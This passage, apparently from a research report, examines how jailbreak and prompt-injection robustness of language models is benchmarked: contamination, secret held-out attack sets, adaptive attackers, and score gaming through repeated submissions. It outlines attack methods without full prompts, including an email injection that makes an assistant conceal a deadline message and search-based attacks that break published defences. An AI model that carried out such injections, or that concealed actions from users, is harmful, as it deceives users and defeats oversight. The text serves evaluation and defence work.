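Training can also protect against variants of an attack. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave several defences one successful example of each of six attack strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at other harmful goals. The best defence was an input filter trained on these imitations and harmless prompts. It cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new prompts that used the same strategies, and by 93.6% on variants it hadn't seen, such as a request in a different code.

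A simpler defence, which recognised attacks by text patterns, did well against the original versions but lost much more of its effect on the variants, as one would expect if it had mostly learned strings and style. The trained filter seems to have learned something closer to the underlying tricks. But both defences were tested on strategies they had already been exposed to, and the target models, such as GPT-4o, are long out of date.

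Even an attack that no longer works can be useful for training. In *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how often ten kinds of attack worked on an undefended Llama-3-8B, and how much protection the model gained from seeing examples of each in its prompt. Role-play never worked on the undefended model, but examples of it gave the second-best protection against a range of attacks. An attack that adds an optimised string of characters was the most successful, at 62%, but examples of it ranked only seventh for protection. One small model and ten kinds of attack are too few for a general rule, but the results suggest that testers who retire an attack from a suite should still pass it on to developers.

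Training on a benchmark's attacks may make a model much safer, but the benchmark no longer measures by how much. Similarly, if a student does well on an exam after practising on the same paper, the teacher can't tell whether the student has learned the subject.

Part of the disagreement is about what the score should estimate. Some attackers copy prompts from the internet, and a low success rate on published prompts is accurate for them, even if the model has memorised every prompt. The same figure probably underestimates how often an attacker who can invent or adapt attacks would succeed. A developer can therefore defend both its training and its score, as long as it describes the score as resistance to known attacks.

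Protection may not carry over to other topics either. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) define a universal jailbreak as an attack that succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas of misuse. When experts chose how to combine known techniques, they found ten universal jailbreaks that worked in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. Timm and colleagues don't establish what xAI changed, but a test on biology alone would have made Grok 4.5 look much more robust than Grok 4.3.

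### How can testers find out what a model has learned?

Testers can write new versions of known attack techniques. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and adapted them instead of copying the prompts, because they expected companies to have patched the widely shared versions. They then combined techniques at random into 1,000 attacks. This produced 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The zeros are better evidence of robustness than zeros on published prompts would be, although the attacks still relied on known techniques.

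To check for contamination, testers should run the original prompts as well as fresh versions of them. If the originals fail and the fresh versions succeed, the model may have learned to resist only the exact wording or style of the originals. But the fresh versions may also be stronger attacks, so testers need to run both sets on a model trained before the originals were published and compare the results. The figures below are invented.

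| Attack success rate (invented figures) | Published attacks | Fresh constructions |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained before publication | 50% | 60% |
| Model trained after publication | 10% | 40% |

The older model can't have trained on either set of attacks, so its score being 10 points lower on the fresh set suggests that those attacks are somewhat stronger. The newer model scores 30 points lower on the fresh set, and the extra 20 points may come from training on the published attacks. The newer model is still more robust, since it scores 20 points higher than the older one on the fresh attacks, but its 40-point lead on the published attacks exaggerates the progress.

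Like any reference model, the older model has to be one that researchers didn't use to develop the attacks. Otherwise its 50% could be unusually high, which would account for part of the apparent contamination. When scores are close to 0% or 100%, testers should compare them in log-odds.

Testers can also compare a chat model's scores on attacks published before and after its training ended. The later attacks may be stronger, so testers also need to run both sets on an older model for comparison. Companies can update their filters after training ends, so the check works best on the model without its filters.

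Dates are especially useful for detectors, because a random split often puts near-copies of the same jailbreak in both the training and test sets. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) provides ten months of time-stamped prompts, so a detector can be trained on earlier months and tested on later ones. One of its detectors started with human labels for the first month's prompts, then kept retraining on its own labels. It performed as well as a detector that had correct labels for the whole period. This result is encouraging for the defence, but retraining makes the monthly scores harder to compare, because each comes from a slightly different detector.

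Testers can also hold out whole collections of prompts. Neves and colleagues cite a study in which ordinary splits inflated a measure of detector performance by up to 8.4 points compared with this method.

Testers can check whether a model refuses anything that looks like an attack by putting harmless requests in jailbreak templates. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests in a role-play template and 90% of harmless ones in the same template, it is refusing mostly because of the role-play. Testers should also send the harmless requests without the template, in case the model refuses those too.

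A general test of harmless prompts can easily miss this problem. Peng and colleagues measured refusals on ordinary ChatGPT queries, few of which are likely to resemble a jailbreak. Maple and colleagues recommend reading robustness scores alongside capability scores, because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". But a model can do well on a capability test and still refuse every harmless role-play, so testers also need the wrapped requests.

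### Can testers just generate new prompts?

Replacing the prompts regularly makes it harder for models to pass by memorising strings. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) describe an automated method for this, JBDistill, in *Jailbreak Distillation*. They start with 200 HarmBench requests and run existing attacks on four small open models. From the resulting pool they select 500 prompts, favouring those that broke the most models. The selected prompts worked 81.8% of the time on ten other models, compared with 53.1% for a random selection from the same pool. Testers can renew the benchmark by running the process again, optionally with new attacks or models.

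Zhang and colleagues generated a second set with none of the original prompts and compared the ten models' rankings on the two sets. The rank correlation was 0.822, which means that 41 of the 45 pairs of models kept the same order.

This is good evidence that a regenerated set can rank models in much the same way, but similar rankings don't put the scores on one scale. Every model's attack success rate could be 20 points higher on the new set without any change in the ranking. Testers would still have to rerun some old models on the new set to link the two.

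Regenerating the set with the same attacks and seed prompts replaces only the strings. A model that has learned the style of these attacks could do just as well on the new set. Zhang and colleagues also didn't measure unnecessary refusals, so a model that refused everything would rank first.

Regenerated prompts can still help detect contamination. Testers could generate two sets with the same process, publish one and keep the other private. If later models improve much more on the published set, they have probably trained on it. The two sets should be about equally difficult, unlike sets written by different people in different styles, and testers can confirm this on older models.

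### How long do public benchmarks last?

In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) scored 26 AI capability and safety benchmarks on how well they guard against misleading results. Their scoring system, BenchRisk, includes a longevity score from 0 to 100, which is higher for benchmarks with more precautions against going out of date. For example, AILuminate gains points because developers can't run the official test whenever they like.

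AILuminate scored 75 for longevity, and the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, scored 52. The other 24 benchmarks scored between 0 and 28. The public version of ARC-AGI scored only 9.

These scores are expert ratings of precautions, so they don't show how many months a benchmark will last. At least one of the BenchRisk researchers also helped create AILuminate. McGregor and colleagues looked at how quickly models overtook people on seven benchmarks. Progress was slowest on the private ARC-AGI, but they consider seven benchmarks far too few to draw a conclusion.

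McGregor and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to the goals of academic researchers, who publish their test data so that others can reproduce the results. Developers can then train on that data, by accident or on purpose. They don't think every benchmark should become secret, since public ones are useful for research, but they recommend more confidentiality for those that people use to decide whether a model is safe to deploy.

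## Can secret attack sets keep a benchmark valid, and for how long?

Developers can't train a model on attacks they have never seen, so some testers keep a secret collection of attacks, called a held-out attack set. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, builds its sets from public contests that offer prizes for breaking AI agents.

### From public contest to private benchmark

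Gray Swan's largest contest, held with the UK AI Security Institute, ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants tried to make AI agents misbehave in 44 specific ways, and 62,000 of their 1.8 million attempts against 22 models succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). Gray Swan turned some of the successful attacks into the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models, not just the one they were written for. Gray Swan runs the test itself and reports the chance that at least one attack succeeds within 1, 10 or 100 attempts.

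A later contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, covered only indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email contains the attacker's text. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks an important deadline email as read and leaves it out of the summary it gives the user. In most scenarios, a program checks for the harmful action and a language model checks whether the agent's final answer conceals it.

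Participants succeeded 8,648 times. For the benchmark, Gray Swan kept up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total.

### Why old attacks can flatter new models

Every attack in such a set has beaten at least one model in the contest. A model released later can get a better score without being more robust, because it is tested only on attacks that people found on other models, and nobody looked for its particular weaknesses.

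Suppose there are 100 possible attacks, and two models each fail on ten of them, with four in common, so they are equally robust. If only the first model is in the contest, testers will keep the ten attacks that succeed against it. On this set, the first model fails all ten attacks and the second fails four.

The Arena results show how large this effect can be. Dziemian and colleagues reran the 2,679 kept attacks on all 13 models, and 2.5% of them (about 67) succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. Participants had originally found 44 of the attacks on Opus 4.5 itself, and at least half of these worked again. Without those 44 attacks, the model's attack success rate would have been between about 0.9% and 1.7%. So if Anthropic had released the same model just after the contest, its rate could have been a third to two thirds lower.

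The set also contains many more attacks on weak models than on strong ones. It has 344 attacks that participants found on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only the 44 from Opus 4.5. None of the 276 attacks from Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. A robust new model will therefore resist much of the set. Testers could report results separately for each source model, but the set has the fewest attacks from the strongest models, and those attacks matter most.

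A lower success rate for old attacks can still reflect real progress. Of the kept attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the contest, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 344 kept attacks first found against Gemini 2.5 Pro can't explain a gap that large. Even if all 344 worked again, at least 37% of the others must have worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while at most 18% of them worked on Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro clearly resists these attacks better, but nobody in the contest had tried to find attacks that work on it in particular.

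Anthropic's tests of browser agents show how much the source of the attacks can matter. The Claude Mythos Preview report used attacks that professional testers had developed against Opus 4.6, while the Opus 4.8 report used new attacks that testers had developed against Opus 4.7. The table gives the share of web environments in which at least one of ten attempts succeeded when no extra safeguards were in place.

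| | Attacks found on Opus 4.6 | Attacks found on Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Model the attacks were found on | 80.4% | 78.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 55.4% | 76.0% |
| Mythos Preview | 0.7% | 14.0% |

Mythos Preview's failure rate was about 20 times higher in the second test than in the first. The second attack set was also harder for Sonnet 4.6, but the same increase in log-odds would have raised Mythos Preview's rate to only about 1.7%. Chance could explain part of the difference, because the 0.7% in the first test came from a single successful attack in 148 environments. The environments also changed between the tests. Another possible reason is that Mythos Preview shares more weaknesses with Opus 4.7 than with Opus 4.6.

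Anthropic warns that attacks found on one model may miss the weaknesses of another, and any very low score should carry this caveat. The 0.7% looked close to immunity, and even the 14.0% came from attacks that nobody had developed against Mythos Preview.

### What would a fresh round of attacks show?

Testers can check for this bias by letting people attack the new model directly. They should include some old models in the same contest, because attackers' skill will differ from one contest to the next. In the Arena, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so a few absences could have changed every model's score. Everyone should attack the same scenarios without knowing which model is which. The testers can then compare success rates over all attempts, before selecting any attacks to keep.

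Anthropic and Gray Swan held a similar one-week contest for Opus 4.8. It had 12 scenarios, hid the models' names and allowed each person only one successful attack per scenario on each model. Opus 4.8 did better than Sonnet 4.6 and worse than Opus 4.7. The old secret attacks in ART ranked the three models in the same order as the contest's fresh ones. With extended reasoning on, ART's attack success rates after 100 attempts were 6.0% for Opus 4.7, 9.6% for Opus 4.8 and 15.9% for Sonnet 4.6.

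Opus 4.8 also did better than other companies' comparable models, but that comparison is less controlled. Anthropic tested the Claude models without the extra safeguards in its products, while the other models ran as their companies offer them, with any safeguards those companies include. If anything, this probably put the Claude models at a disadvantage.

A fresh round also lets testers compare how well attacks transfer in each direction. In the example with 100 possible attacks, 40% of the attacks found on either model work on the other, as expected for equally robust models. If most attacks found on the new model also work on the old one, but few found on the old model work on the new one, the new model is probably more robust.

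The Arena results pass this test for Opus 4.5. Attacks that participants found on Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while attacks found on the weakest models almost never worked on Opus 4.5. This pattern is better evidence of its robustness than the 2.5% figure alone.

The reruns also showed that some kept attacks had succeeded partly by luck, since many failed on the same model they had originally worked on. Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack only once per model, and acknowledge that repeated runs would give more stable results. Testers could try each attack several times before adding it to the benchmark.

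### How can secret attacks leak?

Testing a model through a company's servers reveals the attacks to that company. Testers can ask it not to store the prompts or train on them, but they usually can't verify that it has complied. With open-weight models, they can run the test on their own computers.

Developers can also receive the attacks openly. Dziemian and colleagues share attack data with participating companies so that they can make their models safer. Each company gets the complete data on its own models and on the open-weight ones. Dziemian and colleagues don't mention any exception for benchmark attacks, so Anthropic would receive the 337 from its three Claude models and 957 from four open-weight models, or 48% of the set. OpenAI would receive 46%.

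Sharing the data is sensible, since developers can't fix weaknesses they don't know about, but a later Claude or GPT model may have trained on nearly half of this secret set. The benchmark may also favour companies in the project, because others don't receive the data. Gray Swan could avoid both problems by setting aside some successful attacks for testing and sharing only the rest.

Even without seeing the attacks, developers know a lot about the test. Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios, and Gray Swan has published the software needed to run them. A developer could generate its own attacks on the same scenarios and train its model to resist them. The paper also describes 27 attack strategies, with short examples. The exact wording of most attacks remains secret, but the people who wrote them could reuse or share it.

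### How repeated scoring can reveal a hidden set

A developer that gets enough scores can also fit its models to a hidden set without seeing any of the prompts. Suppose the set contains 400 attacks and the developer has 20 versions of a model, each with a true attack success rate of 10%. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the versions' failures are independent and the developer releases the version with the lowest score, that score will average about 7.2%. On fresh attacks, the same version would score about 10%.

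The problem can become much worse if the developer uses each score to decide what to try next, because the developer can then combine many small changes that each improved the score by luck. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis. The error grows roughly with the square root of log k when someone only picks the best of k finished versions, but it can grow with the square root of k when the choices are adaptive. Going from 100 scores to 10,000 would raise the first error by about 40%, but could make the second ten times as large.

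In 2015, Cynthia Dwork, Vitaly Feldman and colleagues proposed a solution in *The reusable holdout*. Applied to attack sets, their method would give the developer a practice set and the testers a hidden set of the same kind. Each time the developer submits a model, the testers compare its scores on the two sets. If the scores are close, the testers only confirm the practice score, which reveals very little about the hidden attacks. If the scores differ by more than a threshold, the testers report the hidden score with some random noise added. They also add noise to the threshold, so that the developer can't work out the hidden score from the testers' decision.

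Each time the scores differ, the testers' answer reveals something about the hidden set and uses up part of a fixed allowance. When the allowance runs out, the testers replace the set. How long a set lasts therefore depends on how many revealing answers they give rather than on its age, so a developer that doesn't overfit can keep testing for a long time.

However, a set of a few hundred attacks may need so much noise that testers can't detect a difference of two or three points between models. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that both sets are random samples from the same source and that the developer learns about the hidden set only through the scores. A simpler precaution is to limit how often a developer can submit models and to publish the number of submissions beside the final score.

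Repeated scoring is probably a small problem for ART if Anthropic receives only a few scores for each release. A few dozen scores on trial versions would be more worrying, especially if the company used them to choose between training methods.

### What did the grading correction do to older scores?

Secret benchmarks can contain errors that outsiders can't find. Anthropic publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. According to a note under the ART chart in the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic and Gray Swan had found and corrected "grading issues" in the benchmark, so the new figures may differ from those in earlier cards. The note gives no details of what was wrong or how much the scores changed.

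On the corrected scale, attackers with 100 attempts had a 16.5% chance of success against Opus 4.5 and 14.8% against Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported the original figure for Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts, which was 63%. Comparing that figure with the new one for Opus 4.6 would suggest an improvement of 48 points, whereas the improvement on the corrected scale is less than two points.

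The grading correction may account for only a small part of the fall from 63% to 16.5%. The Opus 4.5 card had two ART charts, one for indirect prompt injection and one that also included direct attacks by the user, which raised the success rates. The Decoder doesn't specify which chart its figures came from. Anthropic dropped the direct attacks from the Opus 4.6 card, so the attacks and the grading changed at once. The text of the cards doesn't give enough information to separate the two effects, or even to tell whether the correction raised or lowered the scores. Even a rare grading error could have mattered, since false positives add up over 100 attempts.

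Anthropic handled part of the correction well by reporting Opus 4.5 again on the new scale, so readers can compare the two models within one card. But anyone who has the old card, or an article based on it, needs to know that its figures are out of date. The Mythos Preview card repeats the warning, but the ART chart in the Opus 4.8 card omits it.

Anthropic documents some other corrections in much more detail. The changelog in the March 2026 version of its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 records that the model's score on one capability test fell from 53.1% to 53.0% because a better check had found three more cases of cheating. A similar entry for ART would give each model's old and new scores, the number of verdicts that changed and the kind of error, without revealing any attack.

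Secrecy also kept Anthropic from investigating why Opus 4.6 did worse on ART with extended reasoning (21.7%) than without it (14.8%), because Anthropic had no access to the scenarios or the model's responses. The result was surprising because reasoning had helped earlier Claude models. Anthropic didn't see the same pattern in its other prompt injection tests. The chart covers 19 scenarios, so if they count equally, a change in one or two could explain the whole difference. Someone with access to the responses could have checked this quickly.

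### Should testers publish their attacks?

JailbreakBench's public archive of attack prompts lets anyone rerun a test, look for badly chosen prompts and check whether the judge was right. Having the prompts allowed Chouldechova and colleagues, for example, to show that some supposedly forbidden requests were harmless.

MLCommons withholds the exact prompts, templates, code and detailed settings of its jailbreak benchmark, both to prevent developers from fitting models to it and to avoid helping attackers (Maple et al.). Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can review the evidence under controlled conditions. This makes independent checks possible in principle, but MLCommons decides who gets access.

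Gray Swan publishes the scenarios and testing software from the Arena, but not the full set of attacks. It gives the full data to the UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and offers to run the full benchmark on request. It has also released 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. These are useful for research and give attackers little help against the latter. They would make a poor practice set, because Gray Swan chose them for not transferring. A developer whose model resisted all 95 would learn almost nothing about how it would do on the hidden attacks.

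The case for secrecy is strongest while the attacks still work on products people use and testers still score new models with them. It weakens as the attacks age, but researchers will still want to check the old scores. Testers can therefore keep a set secret for a limited time and then release whatever no longer helps attackers.

### Making a secret set easier to trust

A public practice set can make developers less tempted to tune their models to the hidden test. AILuminate has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, which MLCommons divides between a public practice set and a private official test. If a model scores very differently on the two, it may have been trained on the public prompts. Similar scores don't show that the test is still relevant, because both sets become outdated together.

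Testers should also decide in advance when to retire a set, because a set can need retiring quickly. The contest that produced ART ended in April 2025. Anthropic considered the benchmark largely saturated and its scores noisy by the time it released Opus 4.8, because people had found the attacks on earlier models and the scenarios had become too simple. For Opus 5, in July 2026, Anthropic used a newer prompt injection benchmark. TechFeed reports that it has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and that it replaced ART because Claude models had nearly saturated the older benchmark.

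ART therefore remained useful for Claude models for little more than a year, and age alone ended its use. Its replacement may not last long for them either, since Opus 5 already fails only 2.0% of the time with 15 attempts. Other companies' models still have plenty of room to improve. Schneier on Security quotes failure rates of 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A fixed retirement date would probably be too late for the strongest models and too early for the rest. Testers could instead stop using a set to compare the strongest models once most of their failure rates are near zero, and keep using it for weaker ones.

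Dziemian and colleagues plan quarterly updates, each with new scenarios and the latest models. This should keep the attacks current, but testers would still have to link the scores from each update to those from the previous one.

Published hashes can show whether testers have changed a secret set. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different code. Before scoring any models, testers could publish one hash for the complete attack set and another for the grading software. An auditor who later receives the files can recalculate the hashes to check that the files are the originals. In the case of ART, a new hash for the grader would have shown readers that it had changed, even if Anthropic hadn't mentioned it.

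Dziemian and colleagues already use MD5, an old hash function, to find duplicate attacks, but it wouldn't be secure enough for this purpose because someone can deliberately create two files with the same MD5 hash. Testers should use a modern hash function and add a long random string to the file before hashing it, so that nobody can confirm a guess at its contents. A hash can't show that the attacks are good or that nobody has leaked them.

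Those questions need an outside audit. The auditor should rerun a sample of the attacks, have people check a sample of the grades, and examine who had access to the prompts and how often each developer received a score. The UK and US institutes already have the full Arena data, so they could start quickly. But both gave feedback on the scoring and the scenarios, and the UK institute helped sponsor the contest. A research group with no part in the project would be more independent, but Gray Swan would need to give it the same access.

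## What can an adaptive-attack protocol hold constant?

Testers can also avoid stale attacks by creating new ones for each model. The models then face different prompts, so testers have to hold the attacker's conditions constant instead, such as how much the attacker knows and how many attempts it gets. Researchers studying image classifiers ran into this problem years before anyone jailbroke chatbots.

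### What happened with image classifiers

An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels so slightly that people don't notice. Most attacks find these changes with the classifier's gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the output.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to attackers, for example by adding a random step. The usual attacks failed because they depend on the gradient, but the harmful pixel changes still existed. The researchers recovered a usable gradient by averaging over the randomness or by replacing the step that blocked the gradient with a smooth approximation. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly, within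 the limits that each defence's own paper had set for attackers.

Adaptive testing then became normal, but it often wasn't good enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing tools to break 13 more defences, although the creators of nearly all of them had tried adaptive attacks. Some creators had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs an attack designed for it.

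Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, automated as much of the evaluation as they could. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images the previous ones failed to break, and needs no tuning by the user. Three of the attacks use gradients. The fourth uses only the classifier's outputs, which helps when the gradient is misleading. In tests of more than 50 classifiers, all but two were less robust under AutoAttack than the original papers had reported. Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimum test for new defences rather than the ultimate attack.

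*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test and invites outsiders to submit better attacks. It lists each classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved. An earlier project relied entirely on outside submissions and received too few to stay up to date.

AutoAttack also warns users when its gradient-free attack does clearly better than the others. The idea for this warning came from a classifier whose creators had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and repeating the gradient-free attack from 30 starting points reduced it to 7.4%.

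The AutoAttack figure is better for comparing classifiers because they all face the same attacks. The lowest known accuracy is closer to any one classifier's true robustness, but people have had longer to attack older classifiers, so a new one can look better simply because few people have tried to break it.

### Why was this easier for images?

In the main RobustBench test, an attack succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label and no pixel value has changed by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A program can check both conditions, so testers don't have to correct for a judge's mistakes.

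The estimand also stays the same when the attack changes, because it is the share of images that the classifier would label correctly under every permitted change. Each attack gives an upper bound on that share, and a stronger attack gives a tighter bound. Testers can therefore improve AutoAttack without changing what it estimates. By contrast, a language model's attack success rate usually describes an attacker with a particular budget and skill, so a stronger attacker changes the estimand.

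Testers could define a worst case for language models too, as the share of harmful requests for which at least one possible prompt gets the model to comply. But with no limit on the wording, some prompt would probably work for almost every request, so this measure wouldn't distinguish between models.

RobustBench also excludes defences that its standard attacks can't test reliably, including any that behave randomly. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, and many products have filters that outsiders can't inspect, so similar rules would exclude most of the systems people use. Attacks are also harder to search for in text than in images, because an attacker can adjust a pixel slightly but has to replace a whole word or part of one.

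*VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench still the most widely used standard benchmark of its kind, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity partly to its fixed settings. But RobustBench's scores are comparable partly because its scope is narrow. Croce and colleagues warn that a good result doesn't guarantee safety in real use, where attackers aren't limited to tiny pixel changes.

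### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), also presented at USENIX Security in 2026, showed that researchers testing language models were repeating the old mistakes. It examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some add protective instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some filter its inputs or outputs, and some use a hidden check that an injection should disturb.

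The researchers drew on four kinds of search, choosing for each defence the methods they thought most likely to work. One kind uses gradients. Another uses reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model is rewarded for prompts that work and so gets better at writing them. A third keeps the most promising prompts and asks a language model to vary them. The last relies on people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online contest.

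The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although success rates in most of the original evaluations were near zero. For example, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against a model trained to ignore injections, while the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Even the most resistant of the four filters failed 71% of the time.

The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so judging errors can't explain the results. They didn't limit computing power, because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They kept the benchmarks from each defence's own paper where they could, and warn that the figures aren't necessarily comparable across defences. The study is therefore strong evidence that a near-zero score against fixed attacks can be badly misleading, but it can't show which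 defence is best or whether defences are improving.

### Which conditions can testers fix?

A test that is meant to track progress has to specify what Nasr and colleagues left open.

| Condition | What testers should specify |
|---|---|
| Access | Whether the attacker sees only responses, also numerical scores, or the model's weights |
| Knowledge of the defence | Which documents the attacker gets, and how long it has to study them |
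| Queries | The maximum number of attempts per goal, and what counts as an attempt |
| Compute | How much processing the attacker can use between attempts |
| Stopping rule | Whether an attack ends at the first success, and who or what decides that it succeeded |
| Human hours | How many people take part, for how long, and with what experience |
| Attacker model | The exact version, instructions and search code |

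Information about the defence can greatly increase an attack's success rate. One of the 12 defences, MELON, runs the model a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's and checks whether the model takes the same actions. The automated search succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON, and 95% of the time with information about how MELON worked.

The same rule about what attackers may know can also favour one model over another. If attackers may use any public information, they will know much more about a defence that has been public for a year than about one released last week. Testers should give attackers equally detailed documents for both.

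Human effort is the hardest condition to keep constant. Ten hours of work by someone who has spent a year attacking the old model isn't equivalent to ten hours by a beginner. On a subset of the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants' combined attempts succeeded in all of them. The combined figure doesn't show how well a typical person would do.

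### From one round to fifteen

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) describes a benchmark that fixes most of these conditions. It has 21 scenarios in which an AI agent processes text that an attacker partly controls. In one, the agent decides which papers a conference should accept, and the attacker writes an author's reply to the reviewers. The attack succeeds if the agent accepts a paper it should reject. A program checks the result.

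The attacker is a language model that gets up to 15 rounds. After each round, it receives the target's response and feedback from the scoring program, and can change its approach. The target starts a new session each round, with no memory of earlier ones. Jain and colleagues used three models as both attackers and targets and ran 945 of these battles. They then calculated what the attack success rate would have been if the battles had ended earlier.

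| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

All three models look almost invulnerable after one round, but after 15, Gemini fails about one time in six and the overall failure rate is still rising. Opus fails slightly more often than GPT-5.4 after ten rounds and slightly less often after 15, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

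Extra attempts alone probably don't explain the increase. In a smaller experiment on three scenarios, attackers succeeded in 13 of 36 battles when they could see their earlier attempts and the responses, and in none when they couldn't, with a limit of 15 attempts in both cases. A protocol therefore has to specify what the attacker can see of its earlier attempts and the responses, as well as how many attempts it gets.

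The target's memory also affects the attacker's success rate. In another experiment, an Opus attacker succeeded in 57% of battles against targets that started afresh each time, but in 31% against targets that remembered the conversation. Both rates are much higher than in the main test because Jain and colleagues used only three scenarios, which they chose after seeing the first results.

The stopping rule affected the published totals. The abstract that Jain and colleagues submitted to ICML 2026 gives success rates of 8.3% to 19.0% over 15 rounds (121 successes), compared with 7.9% to 16.8% in the revised paper (108 successes). The difference matches the 13 battles that ended early because the original check recorded a success that the revised check doesn't count. Those battles might have succeeded in later rounds, so the revised total could be too low.

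Replaying saved attacks is no substitute for running the attacker again. Jain and colleagues replayed the prompts from 62 successful battles. The prompts worked 67% of the time on the model they were written for and 12% of the time on the other two models. Prompts found on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those found on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

### Reading a curve of success against attempts

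Because the budget matters so much, some developers report attack success rates for several budgets. Widely quoted rates against Claude Opus 4.5 are 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. The Decoder attributes these figures to a Gray Swan benchmark, and the attempt counts match those of ART, whose saved attacks don't adapt to the target. VentureBeat, however, presented them as the results of an adaptive attack in coding environments.

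Anthropic ran an adaptive coding test with Shade, a Gray Swan tool, on models with no additional safeguards, and the Opus 4.5 system card gives very different figures.

| Model and setting | 1 attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% |
| Opus 4.5, standard | 0.7% | 17.5% |
| Sonnet 4.5, extended thinking | 17.7% | 70.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, standard | 29.9% | 87.5% |

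VentureBeat compared figures from different tests, 63.0% for Opus 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5, which makes the two models look similar. On the same adaptive test with extended thinking, the rates were 10.0% and 70.0%, respectively. An adaptive attacker also doesn't always get a higher score. Shade had twice as many attempts as the ART attacker but succeeded far less often, probably because the tasks were so different.

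The shape of a curve can also indicate how much attack success varies across scenarios. If every attempt in ART had the same independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The actual figure was 63.0%, which suggests that some scenarios resist nearly all of the attacks, while others are much easier to break.

A comparison between two curves can depend on how people summarise it. Simon Willison's blog reproduces a chart from Anthropic in which Gemini 3 Pro fails 12.5% of the time when an attacker gets one attempt and 92.0% when the attacker gets 100. The ratio of its failure rate to that of Opus 4.5 falls from 2.7 to 1.5, but the gap in percentage points grows from about 8 to 29. It would be accurate to write that the advantage of Opus 4.5 shrinks with more attempts or that it grows, so it is better to publish the whole curve.

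Testers can estimate the score for a smaller budget on an adaptive curve by cutting each run short, as Jain and colleagues did, but some attackers adjust their search to the budget. For example, the main method in AutoAttack explores for longer when it has more steps, so it progresses more slowly at first but finds stronger attacks later. The first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run therefore produce a weaker attack than a run designed for 100 steps. If the score at a small budget matters, testers should run the attacker with that budget.

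### What if the attacker gets better?

The main objection to adaptive testing is that a stronger attacker can raise the attack success rate against an unchanged target. Jain and colleagues' results show how large this effect can be. The table gives the attack success rate over 15 rounds for each attacker-target pair.

| Attacker | Target: Opus 4.6 | Target: GPT-5.4 | Target: Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
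| Opus 4.6 | 14.3% | 15.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
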